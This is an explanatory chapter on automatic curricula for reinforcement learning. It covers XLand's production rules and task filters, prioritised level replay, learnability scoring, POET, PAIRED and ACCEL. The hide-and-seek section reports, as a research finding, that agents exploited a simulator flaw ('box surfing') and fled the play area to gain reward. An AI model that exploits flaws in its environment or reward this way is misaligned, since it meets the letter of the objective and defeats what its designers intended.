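In the first XLand, objects keep their shape and color and behave the same way in every task, so an agent can apply what it learns about them everywhere. XLand 2.0, in which AdA trained, also varies what happens when objects meet.

It does this with *production rules*. Each rule has a condition, which is one relation or its negation, and a list of objects to create. When the condition becomes true, the objects named in it vanish and the new ones appear. A simple chain might look like this:

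1. If the yellow sphere is near the black cube, replace both with a purple cube.
2. If the player holds the purple cube, replace it with a black pyramid.

The generator draws a goal, adds one to four rules that the player must trigger in sequence, and puts the ingredients for the first rule into the world. For example, the goal might be to hold the black pyramid in a world that starts without one, so the player has to make it.

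It then makes the task harder by adding up to ten objects that play no part in the solution and dead-end rules that waste the ingredients. For example, a third rule could turn the yellow sphere and a purple pyramid into a useless black sphere. An agent that pushes everything together would lose the yellow sphere and could not get it back before the task resets. Even with tight limits on the number of objects and rules, this system allows at least 10⁴⁰ tasks.

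The rules can be visible to the agent or hidden in one of three ways:

- The agent learns that a rule exists, but not what triggers it or what it produces.
- One kind of object is masked wherever it occurs in the rules.
- The agent learns which objects matter, but not whether they must be near each other, touching or in some other relation.

When rules are hidden, tasks that look identical can need different solutions, so the agent has to experiment. DeepMind's researchers wrote four test tasks with the same layout, goal and number of hidden rules, so the agent's first observation doesn't show which one it is facing. In the first, the agent only has to bring together two objects of the same colour. The second requires all three rules, and the third has two dead ends. In the fourth, the agent must destroy a black sphere before making the goal object. If it makes the object first, the sphere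 and the object both vanish as soon as nothing blocks the line between them.

XLand 2.0 runs each task several times in a row, as a series of *trials*, so that the agent can experiment and learn from its mistakes. The world resets after each trial but the agent's memory doesn't, so an agent that ruins the ingredients in the first trial can avoid that mistake in the second. During training, AdA got between one and six trials of 10 to 40 seconds each. Unlike the first XLand agents, it also received its latest reward as an observation, which helped it tell whether an experiment had worked.

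Some of the hand-written tests go against habits that training encourages. In "Push, don't lift", lifting an object destroys it, although nearly all the training tasks require lifting. In "Don't peek", the player earns a reward from the start but destroys any object it looks at, so its best strategy is to stare at the sky.

XLand 2.0 also dropped parts of the earlier goal language. Each goal is a single relation or its negation, and none of the relations involve floors. To make a location matter, the generator can freeze an object in place and have the player bring something to it. Chains of rules replace "and", and two rules that create the same object can replace "or".

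### Open versions

DeepMind released neither version of XLand, so other researchers couldn't check its results or build on the environment. Training AdA also took a lot of computing power, about five weeks on 64 of Google's specialised AI chips.

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) argue in *XLand-MiniGrid* that costs like these had pushed most research on adaptive agents towards very simple settings such as basic navigation. Their free alternative keeps the goals and production rules but replaces the 3D world with a flat grid. In one task, the agent has to put a blue pyramid beside a purple square, which turns the pair into a red circle, and then carry the red circle to a green one. If the purple square ends up beside a yellow circle instead, the agent can't finish the task in that trial.

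The grid version lacks physics and camera images but runs much faster. Thousands of copies run at once on a graphics chip, so agents can train at millions of steps per second. Nikulin and colleagues also published fixed sets of up to three million rule combinations, with as many as 18 rules in one task, so that different laboratories can compare methods on the same tasks. Several other research projects, including ARLBench, already used the software when the paper came out. Its standard agents still struggled with new tasks, even in the simpler sets.

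*Using Unity to Help Solve Reinforcement Learning* (Brennan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) presents OpenXLand, which keeps the third dimension and runs on Unity, the commercial game engine that DeepMind used. It comes with six million terrains and six million sets of rules, which make 36 trillion pairs, a figure to treat with the same caution as DeepMind's. Unlike XLand 2.0, OpenXLand lets a production rule depend on several relations at once. Users can add their own terrain pieces, objects and types of rule through a visual editor.

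Both projects let researchers outside DeepMind study how agents adapt to hidden rules. Neither is an exact copy of XLand, so an agent's performance in them is only indirect evidence about the original results.

### What the goal language can and cannot express

The main advantage of a hand-written goal language is that programs can analyse the goals. The simulator tracks every object's position, so it can compute the reward exactly, without a model acting as judge. A program can also determine whether two differently worded goals give the same reward in every situation. DeepMind used such comparisons to keep its tests separate from training, rejecting any training game that matched a test game, either directly or after swapping colours.

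Giving a player another option in its goal formula can never lower its best achievable return, because the player can ignore that option, while adding a condition to an existing option can never raise the return. DeepMind built this property into the agent's network, which estimates the value of each option separately and can switch to whichever has the highest estimate.

These checks have limits. A goal can be logically valid but physically impossible, such as one that requires the same cube to be on two floors at opposite ends of the world. An exact definition can also differ from the ordinary meaning of a word. For example, two players can hold the same object at once, so a designer who wants only one of them to have it must add "and the opponent is not holding it".

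The greater limitation is what the language can't express. In the first XLand, the reward depends only on the present moment, so a goal can't require one event to happen before another or forbid an event that leaves no trace. XLand 2.0 partly gets around this because its objects can serve as a record of past events. For example, if a purple cube can appear only when two objects meet, its presence shows that they met.

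| Instruction | First XLand | XLand 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the yellow sphere while standing on the orange floor | Yes, with two relations joined by "and" | Only roughly, by having the player bring the sphere to a frozen object |
| Hold either of two spheres | Yes, with two options | Yes, if holding either one creates the goal object |
| Combine two objects, then carry the result to a third | No | Yes, with a production rule |
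| Hold the sphere for exactly ten seconds, then put it down | No | No |
| Tidy the room | Only if someone first defines "tidy" using the relations | Only if someone first defines "tidy" using the relations and rules |

The last row shows why this design works better for games than for office jobs. Someone has to translate every goal into positions, lines of sight and contact between objects, and most of what people want from an assistant can't be described that way. Free-form code can express far more goals, but arbitrary code has no short table of combinations to check, and there is no general way to prove that two goals are the same or that a goal isn't trivial.

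## Selecting tasks the agent can learn from

A goal formula can be enough to identify a trivial game, but whether a particular agent is ready to learn from a game also depends on what that agent can already do. DeepMind therefore had each XLand agent try every proposed task before training on it. Later projects have looked for ways to make the same choice more accurately or with less computation.

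### Why random tasks waste training

Random XLand games waste training time, much as random mazes do. Most are too hard for a beginning agent, which can't find a sphere, let alone carry one up a ramp past an opponent, and an expert agent will already have mastered many of them.

If an agent can learn from only one random task in twenty, training on random tasks wastes 95% of the computing power. The tasks it can learn from also change as it improves, so a list of useful tasks chosen at the start would go out of date.

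### XLand's filter

Stooke and colleagues call their solution *dynamic task generation*. A program first assembles a candidate task from a terrain, a game and any co-players. DeepMind had saved the terrains at different stages of an earlier agent's training, so they range from open rooms to awkward mazes.

The agent then plays the proposed task ten times. A *control policy*, which picks its actions at random, also plays it ten times. The task enters training only if it meets three conditions:

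- The agent rarely scores high. The share of its attempts with a return above m_s must be less than m_solved.
- The agent usually beats the random policy. The share of its attempts that do so by more than m_> must be greater than m_>cont.
- The random policy does badly. Its average return must be less than m_cont.

Returns in XLand run from 0 to 900. Stooke and colleagues suggest, as an example, m_s = 450, m_solved = 0.1, m_> = 2, m_>cont = 0.9 and m_cont = 5. With only ten attempts, a share below 0.1 means none and a share above 0.9 means all ten.

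Here are three invented tasks with those thresholds:

| Task | Agent's returns | Random policy's returns | Agent's attempts above 450 | Agent's attempts that beat random by more than 2 | Random policy's average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the opponent's sight among high walls | 380 to 440 | 320 to 360 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 340 | Reject |
| Put the black pyramid on an upper floor | 0 nine times, 30 once | Always 0 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 | Reject |
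| Hold a yellow sphere that starts behind a hill | 40 to 310 | 0 nine times, 10 once | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 | Keep |

In the hiding task, the walls hide the player so well that even a random policy earns 340 points, far above the limit of 5. A high return is therefore little evidence of skill. The pyramid task is too hard for now, because the agent beat the random policy only once. In the sphere task, the agent always makes some progress but never scores very high, and its success clearly comes from its own actions.

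The sphere task will drop out of training once the agent scores 460 in one attempt out of ten. The share of high scores is then 0.1, and the filter rejects a task as too easy unless that share is below 0.1.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. An agent with a 10% chance of scoring above 450 will never do so in ten attempts about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so some tasks remain after they should have been removed.

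The example thresholds are also stricter than the settings in the paper's appendix, where m_s is 375, m_solved is 1 and m_>cont is 0. With those settings, a task is too easy only if all ten attempts score above 375, and too hard only if no attempt beats the random policy by the required margin. The pyramid task would pass both tests, which seems sensible because an agent that succeeds once in ten tries has something to learn from.

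XLand generates tasks with a proposal rule and then filters them. The rule has no reward of its own, and training doesn't change how it puts together terrains and games, although the pool of possible co-players grows. PAIRED, by contrast, trains its generator to maximize regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the learner's. Filtering is simpler and more stable than training a generator, but a filter can only choose among the tasks it is given. If one proposal in a million would teach the agent some rare skill, XLand has to generate and test about a million proposals to find it.

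### Populations, generations and self reward-play

No fixed set of thresholds is likely to suit both a beginner and an expert. DeepMind therefore trained a population of agents side by side, each with its own thresholds and stream of tasks.

After an initial period, a program compared the agents every 100 million steps on a set of validation tasks. It divided each agent's return on a game by an estimate of the best possible return, based on earlier agents' results. It then calculated the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles of each agent's normalised scores. The 10th percentile is the score that an agent reaches or exceeds on about 90% of games, so it shows weaknesses that an average could hide.

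If one agent was at least as good as another at all three percentiles, and better by more than 1% in total, a copy of it could replace the weaker agent. The copy kept the stronger agent's weights, thresholds and current tasks. Each threshold then had a 50% chance of a small random change. For example, m_solved could go up or down by 0.1. Over time, this process favored thresholds that produced broadly capable agents.

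DeepMind repeated the whole process for five *generations*. The best agent of each generation joined the pool of co-players, which at first held only a player that did nothing and one that moved at random. It also acted as a teacher for the next generation. For the first four billion steps, training pushed the new agents to choose the same actions as the teacher, but only when they weren't already earning a reward. The new agents thus learned how the teacher reached a goal without copying what it did afterwards.

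What the early teachers did afterwards was rather odd. The first two generations trained with *self reward-play*, which pays an agent for achieving its goal and then pays it again for undoing the achievement. The payment at step t is

|rₜ − rₜ₋₁|,

where r is the ordinary reward. Say the goal is to hold the yellow sphere, and the ordinary rewards over six steps are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. From the second step on, the agent's payments are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. It gets paid for picking the sphere up, for dropping it, and for picking it up again, but earns nothing by standing there holding it. The calculation of the return also starts afresh after each payment, so the agent learns to make the next change as quickly as possible.

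Self reward-play helps with exploration. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that moves things around might lose a reward it is already earning, and since XLand's agents can't see their rewards, they can easily learn to leave everything alone. Self reward-play rewards the agent for changing things. It also gives the agent a challenge it can probably meet, because the agent has just created the situation it has to reverse.

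By the end of the second generation, the best agent earned at least some reward on 91% of the test tasks, but its normalised score was only 23% at the 10th percentile and 79% at the median. The last three generations trained on the ordinary reward, and the final agent reached 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median. Scores can exceed 100% because the "best possible" return was an estimate.

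### What each part contributed

Stooke and colleagues tested the parts of their method with *ablations*, experiments that remove one part and train again. In the first set, agents learned from scratch. Those trained with the full method earned some reward on 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps. Removing either dynamic task generation or self reward-play reduced this percentage significantly, and agents trained with neither failed to learn anything useful.

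The second set resembled the third generation, in which agents start with a competent teacher. Removing dynamic task generation cut performance by about 65%. Replacing the evolving population with eight agents on fixed settings cut the best agent's performance by about 20%, and also swapping the specialised network for a simpler one cut it by about another 30%. So choosing the tasks mattered more than either of the other two parts. Performance here is the 10th-percentile score, which reflects the games an agent played worst, so the loss on a typical game may have been smaller.

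To test the value of generations, DeepMind kept training the fourth generation alongside the fifth, which had started again with a good teacher. The fifth overtook the fourth, even when both had trained for the same amount of time.

The mix of tasks also changed in ways that nobody had programmed. From the third generation on, the agents trained against stronger opponents. Later generations played more competitive games, and their goals had fewer options for earning a reward and required more relations to change before the first reward.

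The filter probably explains much of this. In a game like hide and seek, exactly one player earns a point at each of the 900 steps, so two equally good players average 450 each. An agent that outplays its opponent soon scores too high, and the filter removes the game, though it would keep the same game with a stronger opponent. The number of strong opponents also grew, because each generation added its best agent to the pool.

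### Prioritised level replay

XLand's filter gives each proposal a yes or no. *Prioritised level replay*, which Jiang develops, instead gives every level a score and keeps going back to the best ones. The version used to train AdA, DeepMind's follow-up agent, worked like this:

1. The program chooses at random between exploring and replaying. For AdA, it explored 80% of the time.
2. When exploring, it draws a new task, has the agent attempt it, and calculates a score for how much the agent might still gain from it. The agent doesn't train on this attempt.
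3. If the score beats the lowest one in an archive of 1,000 tasks, the new task goes in and the lowest-scoring task drops out.
4. When replaying, it picks a task from the archive, trains the agent on it, and updates the task's score.

The original method also trained on the newly drawn levels. Jiang later restricted training to replayed levels, which provides better theoretical guarantees.

The choice in step 4 depends on a task's score and on its *staleness*, meaning how long ago the agent last trained on it. Staleness matters because an old score describes an agent that no longer exists. The probability of choosing task i is

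P(i) = (1 − τ) × (score share of i) + τ × (staleness share of i).

The program computes the score shares by ranking the tasks, giving each a weight of (1/rank)^(1/β), and dividing each weight by the total. The setting τ controls how much staleness counts, and β controls how much more weight the top-ranked tasks get.

In an archive of three tasks with β = 1 and τ = 0.2, the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the score shares are 55%, 27% and 18%. If the agent last trained on these tasks one, three and six rounds ago, the staleness shares are 10%, 30% and 60%. The final probabilities are about 46%, 28% and 27%. The lowest-ranked task's probability is higher than its score share because its score is the most out of date.

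Jiang's experiments in small grid worlds used β = 0.1, which raises each weight to the tenth power, so the second-ranked level has about a thousandth the weight of the first. A level's rank changes as the agent learns from it, which makes this weighting less extreme than it sounds.

Replay changes how often agents practise each level without changing the levels themselves. On Procgen, the set of 16 generated video games, Jiang found that it significantly narrowed the performance gap between training levels and new ones in seven games, and in ten when combined with UCB-DrAC, another method for improving generalisation.

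### Random choice, filtering and replay compared

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* compares three ways of choosing tasks for AdA: at random, with a filter, and with prioritised replay.

The filter was like the first XLand's, but modified to compare the agent with a control policy that stood still instead of moving at random. A task could now qualify if the agent did clearly worse than this policy in at least three attempts out of ten, as might happen in a game where the player starts with a reward and loses it by touching things. The agent's scores also had to vary between attempts.

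DeepMind scored tasks for replay using the agent's prediction errors. At each step, the agent predicts how much reward is still to come. If it predicts 10 points, then receives 1 and predicts 4 more, its first prediction was off by about 5. Large errors suggest that the agent hasn't yet learned the task. AdA gets several trials at each task, and DeepMind counted only the errors from the last one, because errors are inevitable while the agent is still experimenting.

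Agents trained with either method did much better than agents trained on randomly chosen tasks, both on the first trial and after practice. Replay worked better than the filter, especially when the agents had many trials. Both methods also produced a curriculum that no one had designed, moving from simple tasks to more complex ones.

Random choice did surprisingly poorly, given that the 1,000 test tasks came from the same distribution as the training pool. The agent trained on random tasks had practised on the same mix of tasks as the test, yet it did worse than agents trained on a skewed selection.

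Checking tasks takes computing power, but both methods were still more efficient than random choice when DeepMind counted total computation. By that measure, the filter was slightly ahead early on, perhaps because ten attempts per task are a more reliable test than replay's one, but replay later overtook it. DeepMind trained only one agent per method because it had seen little variation between runs elsewhere. Replay's advantage over the filter is therefore less certain than both methods' advantage over random choice.

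### Regret estimates and learnability

Prediction error is a stand-in for regret. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined how well two popular stand-ins work. MaxMC subtracts the return the agent currently predicts on a level from the highest return it has ever had there. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which results exceeded the agent's predictions.

They tested both in JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot uses laser distance readings to reach a goal without hitting anything. They collected 2,500 levels, with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and calculated both scores for each. MaxMC did not correlate with whether a level was at the edge of the robot's ability. It rose slightly with the success rate, so it tended to favour levels the robot could already do. Positive value loss did a little better, but it was so noisy that it also gave high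 scores to many levels the robot had mastered.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent's predictions are the cause. A robot might always solve a level, for a return of 1, but predict only 0.6 because it can't see the goal from the start. MaxMC then scores the level 0.4, although the robot has nothing left to learn there. If the robot has never solved a level, its highest return there is 0, so the score can't be positive unless the robot predicts a negative return.

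They propose using *learnability* instead. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, learnability is

p(1 − p).

In the formula, p can be read as the chance of getting a success to learn from, and 1 − p as the room left for improvement. Their product is also the variance of a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Tzannetos and colleagues had earlier derived the formula for two simple settings, where picking the task with the highest learnability gives the largest expected improvement at each training step.

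| Success rate p | Learnability p(1 − p) | True regret 1 − p, if the task is solvable and success is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 |

Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. True regret is highest for the hardest task that is still possible.

The method *Sampling for Learnability* uses this formula to choose training levels. With its default settings, it draws 5,000 random levels, measures the agent's success rate on each, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. For the next 50 updates, half of each training batch comes from those levels and half from new random ones, and then the method draws another 5,000 and repeats the process.

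To evaluate Sampling for Learnability, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 random solvable levels, found the ones on which each agent did worst, and ran the agent on those again so that bad luck in the first run wouldn't count against it. In JaxNav with one robot, all the methods did about equally well on average, but agents trained with Sampling for Learnability did better on their worst levels. They also did better in JaxNav with several robots, in a standard maze benchmark, and in XLand-MiniGrid, the flat version of XLand, where Sampling for Learnability and replay were given the same computing time.

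The weakness is in the estimates of regret, not in regret as a target. In JaxNav with one robot, Rutherford and colleagues also trained agents on 1 − p using only levels known to be solvable, and this worked as well as learnability. Without that restriction it did poorly, because impossible levels have a success rate of 0 and so get the highest score. Even a flawed estimate can be useful, as replay's success with AdA shows. But DeepMind's comparison didn't include learnability, so replay may not have been the best choice there either.

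The formula assumes that every attempt either succeeds or fails, so it doesn't directly apply to a game with returns from 0 to 900. Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the returns in such cases. The method also needs many extra attempts, which take little time in a simulator that runs thousands of copies at once but can take longer elsewhere.

### Difficulty filtering and language models

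The same reasoning applies to language models trained with GRPO, which learn nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. With eight attempts per task, this happens less than 1% of the time at a success rate of 0.5, but 43% of the time (0.9⁸) at 0.1 or 0.9. DAPO, a training method that ByteDance published in 2025, discards these groups and draws more tasks until the batch is full.

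Measuring success rates in advance, as Sampling for Learnability does, could be very expensive for long tasks. At Mechanize's figure of $480 for 64 attempts, or $7.50 each, ten attempts at each of 5,000 tasks would cost $375,000 before training began. Measuring success rates from the training attempts themselves avoids most of that cost, although the discarded groups still cost money.

SPADE instead controls difficulty by rewarding its designer for tasks on which a hint helps the solver. A hint can't help much with a task the solver already does perfectly, and it won't help with one the solver can't do even with the hint.

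Language models can also write tasks for an ordinary game-playing network. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) had a language model write levels for Craftax, a game of survival, crafting and combat. Their system, DiCode, creates new levels by altering old ones. An old level is eligible if the agent solves it at least half the time but still mostly fails any existing variants of it. DiCode favours eligible levels with high learnability, and it also uses learnability to decide which levels to replay.

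When they picked the starting levels at random instead, the agent's average return fell only from 48.6 to 46.4, but its success rate against gnome warriors, which appear late in the game, dropped from 14.7% to 0.6%. Careful selection hardly affected the early skills, but the agent made almost no progress on the hardest ones without it.

The same experiments show that selection helps little when the set of tasks is poor. Applied to Craftax's ordinary random worlds, prioritised replay and Sampling for Learnability did no better than training without a curriculum, which reached 41.6. Those worlds differ in where the water, stone and lava are, but all require the same long sequence of skills, so none gives a beginner an easier version of a late stage. The comparison slightly disadvantaged Sampling for Learnability, because the attempts it used for measurement counted towards its training budget.

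Mitsides and colleagues also point out that learnability can be misleading when success depends on chance. If a coin toss decides the outcome of a level, the agent will succeed half the time however much it practises, and the level will keep the maximum score of 0.25. They suggest also tracking whether the success rate is changing. A level that stays at 50% after long practice would then lose its priority, while one that has risen from 20% to 50% would keep it.

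## Training the generator and the agent against each other

A selection rule can pick a useful level only after the generator happens to produce one. The alternative is to train the system that sets the tasks by rewarding it for useful ones. In the simplest version, two learners with opposed goals keep changing each other's task, so they need no generator.

### Hide and seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of agents learned to play hide and seek in a physics simulator. Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. At each step, every hider gets a reward of 1 if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees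 any of them. The seekers get the opposite. For the first 40% of a game the seekers can't move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

The reward doesn't mention boxes or ramps, but the teams went through six strategies:

1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked them.
3. Some 75 million games later, the seekers used ramps to jump into the shelters.
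4. After 10 million more, the hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there.
5. By 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter.
6. The hiders locked every box before building.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. Box surfing exploits a flaw in the simulator that lets agents push themselves along without touching the ground, so a seeker that stands on a box and grips it can move the box around. Some hiders ran out of the play area behind a shield of boxes. A seeker gets the same reward for seeing a hider whether it walked or surfed, so training reinforces both behaviors.

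Scores were a poor guide to progress. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because one or two hiders often ran out of time. The team therefore tried the agents on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. On three of the tasks, they did slightly better than both agents starting from scratch and agents trained to seek out unfamiliar situations. When the task was to build a shelter around a post, they learned a little more slowly than agents starting from scratch, even though they had practiced building shelters in the game. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were too entangled with the game to reuse. They also doubt that more training would produce a seventh strategy, since the objects and the rules never change.

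### POET's terrains and walkers

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, made the terrain change too. Their learner is a simulated two-legged walker, seen from the side. A short list of numbers describes each terrain: the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps, the size of its steps and the roughness of the ground. In the main experiments POET kept 20 terrains, each with its own walker, and repeated three operations:

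1. It makes altered copies of terrains whose walkers score at least 200. A copy can stay only if its walker starts with a score between 50 and 300, and POET favours the most unusual copies.
2. It improves each walker on its own terrain by trying 512 slightly altered versions of the walker's network and moving the weights towards the better ones.
3. It tries walkers on one another's terrains, and a visitor that does better takes over.

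Wang and colleagues trained new walkers from scratch on hard terrains that POET had made and solved. A terrain counts as solved at a score of 230, but the best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a terrain with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. These walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacle, because a fall subtracts 100 points.

The key comparison was with an ordinary curriculum that started on flat ground and raised the obstacles step by step towards one of POET's terrains, using as much training as POET had used to reach that terrain. Agents trained this way often solved terrains in the easiest of three difficulty classes but fell well short in the other two.

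Moving walkers between terrains seems to explain much of POET's advantage. In one run, the walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle on its knees. POET copied it to a terrain with stumps, where it eventually learned to stand and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat terrain, where it scored 349 after more training, compared with 309 for the kneeling walker after the same amount of training. When Wang and colleagues turned off these moves, POET solved no terrain in the hardest class.

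POET had already solved all the target terrains, which biases the comparison in its favour. Nobody knows how often it would reach a terrain chosen by someone else. POET also trains a specialist for each terrain, and each of the main runs took about ten days on 256 processor cores. The limits of 50 and 300 are specific to this walker's scoring system, so a builder with a different environment would have to find new ones.

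### Three ways to reward a generator

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis, Jaques and colleagues looked for a rule that would work in any environment. In *unsupervised environment design*, a developer supplies an environment with some settings left open, such as the positions of the walls. An *environment policy* Λ then takes the learner's current policy π and assigns a probability to every possible combination of settings θ. The simplest environment policy ignores π and chooses levels at random.

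The following table applies three such rules to three invented mazes.

| Maze | Best achievable return | Learner's return | Regret | Random choice | Lowest learner return | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible: walls seal off the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 of the time | Always | Never |
| Mastered: the goal is beside the start | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 1/3 of the time | Never | Never |
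| Just out of reach: the goal is behind a long wall | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1/3 of the time | Never | Always |

The learner gets its lowest return in the sealed maze, but its regret there is zero because no policy could do better. A generator rewarded for low returns therefore picks the one maze where the learner can't learn anything.

Dennis and colleagues connect these rules to a long debate in decision theory about how to choose when the probabilities are unknown. Choosing environments at random matches Laplace's principle of treating all cases as equally likely. Choosing them for the lowest return matches Abraham Wald's rule of making the worst outcome as good as possible, and choosing them for the highest regret matches Leonard Savage's rule of minimizing the largest regret.

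Regret can also favour the easier of two mazes that the learner fails. In these experiments, an agent that reaches the goal at step M of an episode of at most T steps earns

1 − 0.9 × M/T.

With T = 250, reaching a goal 10 steps away gives a reward of 0.96, and reaching one 100 steps away gives 0.64. If the learner reaches neither goal, the regrets equal these rewards, so the generator gets a higher reward for building the easier maze. Once the learner can solve that maze, its regret drops and the generator has to build a harder one. If every success gave a reward of 1, both mazes would have a regret of 1 and the generator's reward would not favor starting with the easier one.

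### PAIRED step by step

PAIRED estimates the best achievable return on a level with the help of a second learner. The *protagonist* is the agent the developer wants to train. The *antagonist* has the same abilities but is on the generator's side. One round of training goes like this:

1. The generator builds a maze on a grid of 13 by 13 squares by placing the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 walls.
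2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. It updates the generator and the antagonist to increase that number, and the protagonist to reduce it.

If the antagonist's returns are 0, 0.7 and 0.8 and the protagonist's are 0, 0 and 0.3, the estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average, or 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. In a sealed maze it is 0 − 0 = 0. The estimate uses the antagonist's best attempt because comparing averages would give 0 when both agents solve a maze half the time, even though the protagonist could clearly still improve.

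This estimate is a noisy reward for the protagonist and the antagonist, because it depends partly on the other agent's luck. Both agents learned to solve longer mazes when they trained on the ordinary maze reward and only the generator trained on regret.

An untrained generator also has to produce some solvable mazes by chance. When Dennis and colleagues tried a generator that filled in the grid square by square, its agents ended up solving mazes with a shortest path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the usual version. This is probably because most of the generator's early mazes were impossible, so the regret was always 0 and it had nothing to learn from.

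### The minimax regret theorem

A *minimax regret* policy keeps its largest regret on any level as small as possible:

π ∈ argmin over policies π′ of [ max over levels θ of Regret(π′, θ) ].

Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED gives the protagonist such a policy if two assumptions hold. Training must have reached a *Nash equilibrium*, where none of the three (the generator and the two agents) can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The generator and the antagonist must also be coordinated, meaning that they couldn't raise the regret by changing their behaviour together.

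The proof treats the generator and the antagonist as one player because they have the same objective and act together. The protagonist loses whatever that player gains, so this is a two-player zero-sum game. The minimax theorem guarantees that each player's equilibrium strategy in such a game minimises its worst-case loss. The protagonist's loss is its regret, so its equilibrium strategy minimises its worst-case regret.

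Without coordination, the protagonist is only guaranteed to do at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which means little if the antagonist performs poorly. If the protagonist did worse on some level, the generator would switch to that level, and the protagonist could then do better by copying the antagonist.

A further theorem gives conditions under which every minimax regret policy succeeds on every solvable level. Some policy must succeed on all of these levels, and every outcome must be a clear success or a clear failure, meaning that returns within each class differ by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. The policy that succeeds on all solvable levels then has a regret smaller than this gap on every level. A policy that fails a solvable level has a regret at least as large as the gap there, so that policy can't be a minimax regret policy.

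Maximising the average return doesn't have this property. Suppose the best possible score on each of five levels is 100, and 75 or above counts as success. One policy scores 75 on every level, and another scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth. The second policy has the higher average, 80 against 75, but it fails a level, and its worst regret is 100, against 25 for the first.

PAIRED's own mazes don't meet the theorem's conditions, because the return for a success ranges from 0.1 to almost 1, a spread of about 0.9, while the gap between the worst success and a failure is only 0.1. In a long maze where the best achievable return is 0.3, regret can't exceed 0.3, so an agent whose regret is already higher in another maze could fail this one every time without raising its worst-case regret.

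The evidence that PAIRED helps in mazes is therefore mainly experimental. Dennis and colleagues tested agents on mazes designed by hand, with ten attempts per maze for each of five training runs. In a maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents whose generator was rewarded for low returns and 0% for agents trained on random mazes. In a harder one called Maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in only 18% of attempts, and both other groups in 0%. Random placement hardly ever produces long corridors, but PAIRED's generator had learned to build structures like them.

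### When one learner falls behind

PAIRED measures regret only against what the antagonist can do. If neither agent can open a locked door, every maze that requires opening one has an estimated regret of 0, and the generator gets no reward for building it. Using the best of several agents as the antagonist should have helped, but Dennis and colleagues got worse results, perhaps because the generator was no longer paired with one fixed agent.

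Training may also never reach an equilibrium. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which PAIRED designed tracks for a car-racing game. Early on, the generator found tracks that the antagonist drove well and the protagonist drove badly, and the protagonist never caught up. Because these tracks continued to produce regret, the generator made them simpler instead of harder. After five million steps the protagonist still couldn't drive a plain round track, although the antagonist, trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks, could.

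The most common problem with the mazes was a lack of variety. The generator gets a single reward after finishing a whole maze, so it is hard to tell which of its choices helped, and it tended to settle on a few designs too early.

Mediratta and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how varied a policy's choices are. The other was to have the protagonist imitate the antagonist, which can already solve the levels in question. They trained agents on mazes with up to 25 walls and tested them on 12 others:

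| Training method | Average share of attempts solved |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED with imitation | 18% |
| PAIRED with the entropy bonus | 45% |
| PAIRED with both | 59% |
| Robust prioritised level replay | 64% |

The remedies more than doubled PAIRED's score, but that only brought it roughly level with replaying good random mazes, which needs no trained generator. In car racing, the repaired PAIRED beat replay on copies of real Formula 1 tracks, and the best version had both agents imitate each other. But in mazes with up to 60 walls, the entropy bonus worked best without imitation. Anyone using PAIRED would probably have to repeat this tuning for each new environment.

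### Editing levels instead of designing them

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, which adds editing to prioritised level replay instead of training a generator. ACCEL begins with very simple levels, such as empty rooms. After the agent trains on a level from the archive, ACCEL makes a few random edits to that level, such as adding or removing a wall, and archives the edited version if its estimated regret is high enough.

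This method uses POET's idea of building on earlier terrains, but with regret instead of hand-set limits on scores. It works only if small edits usually cause small changes in regret, a condition similar to the smoothness DeepMind wanted in XLand. It estimates regret using positive value loss, the noisy proxy that Rutherford and colleagues later criticised.

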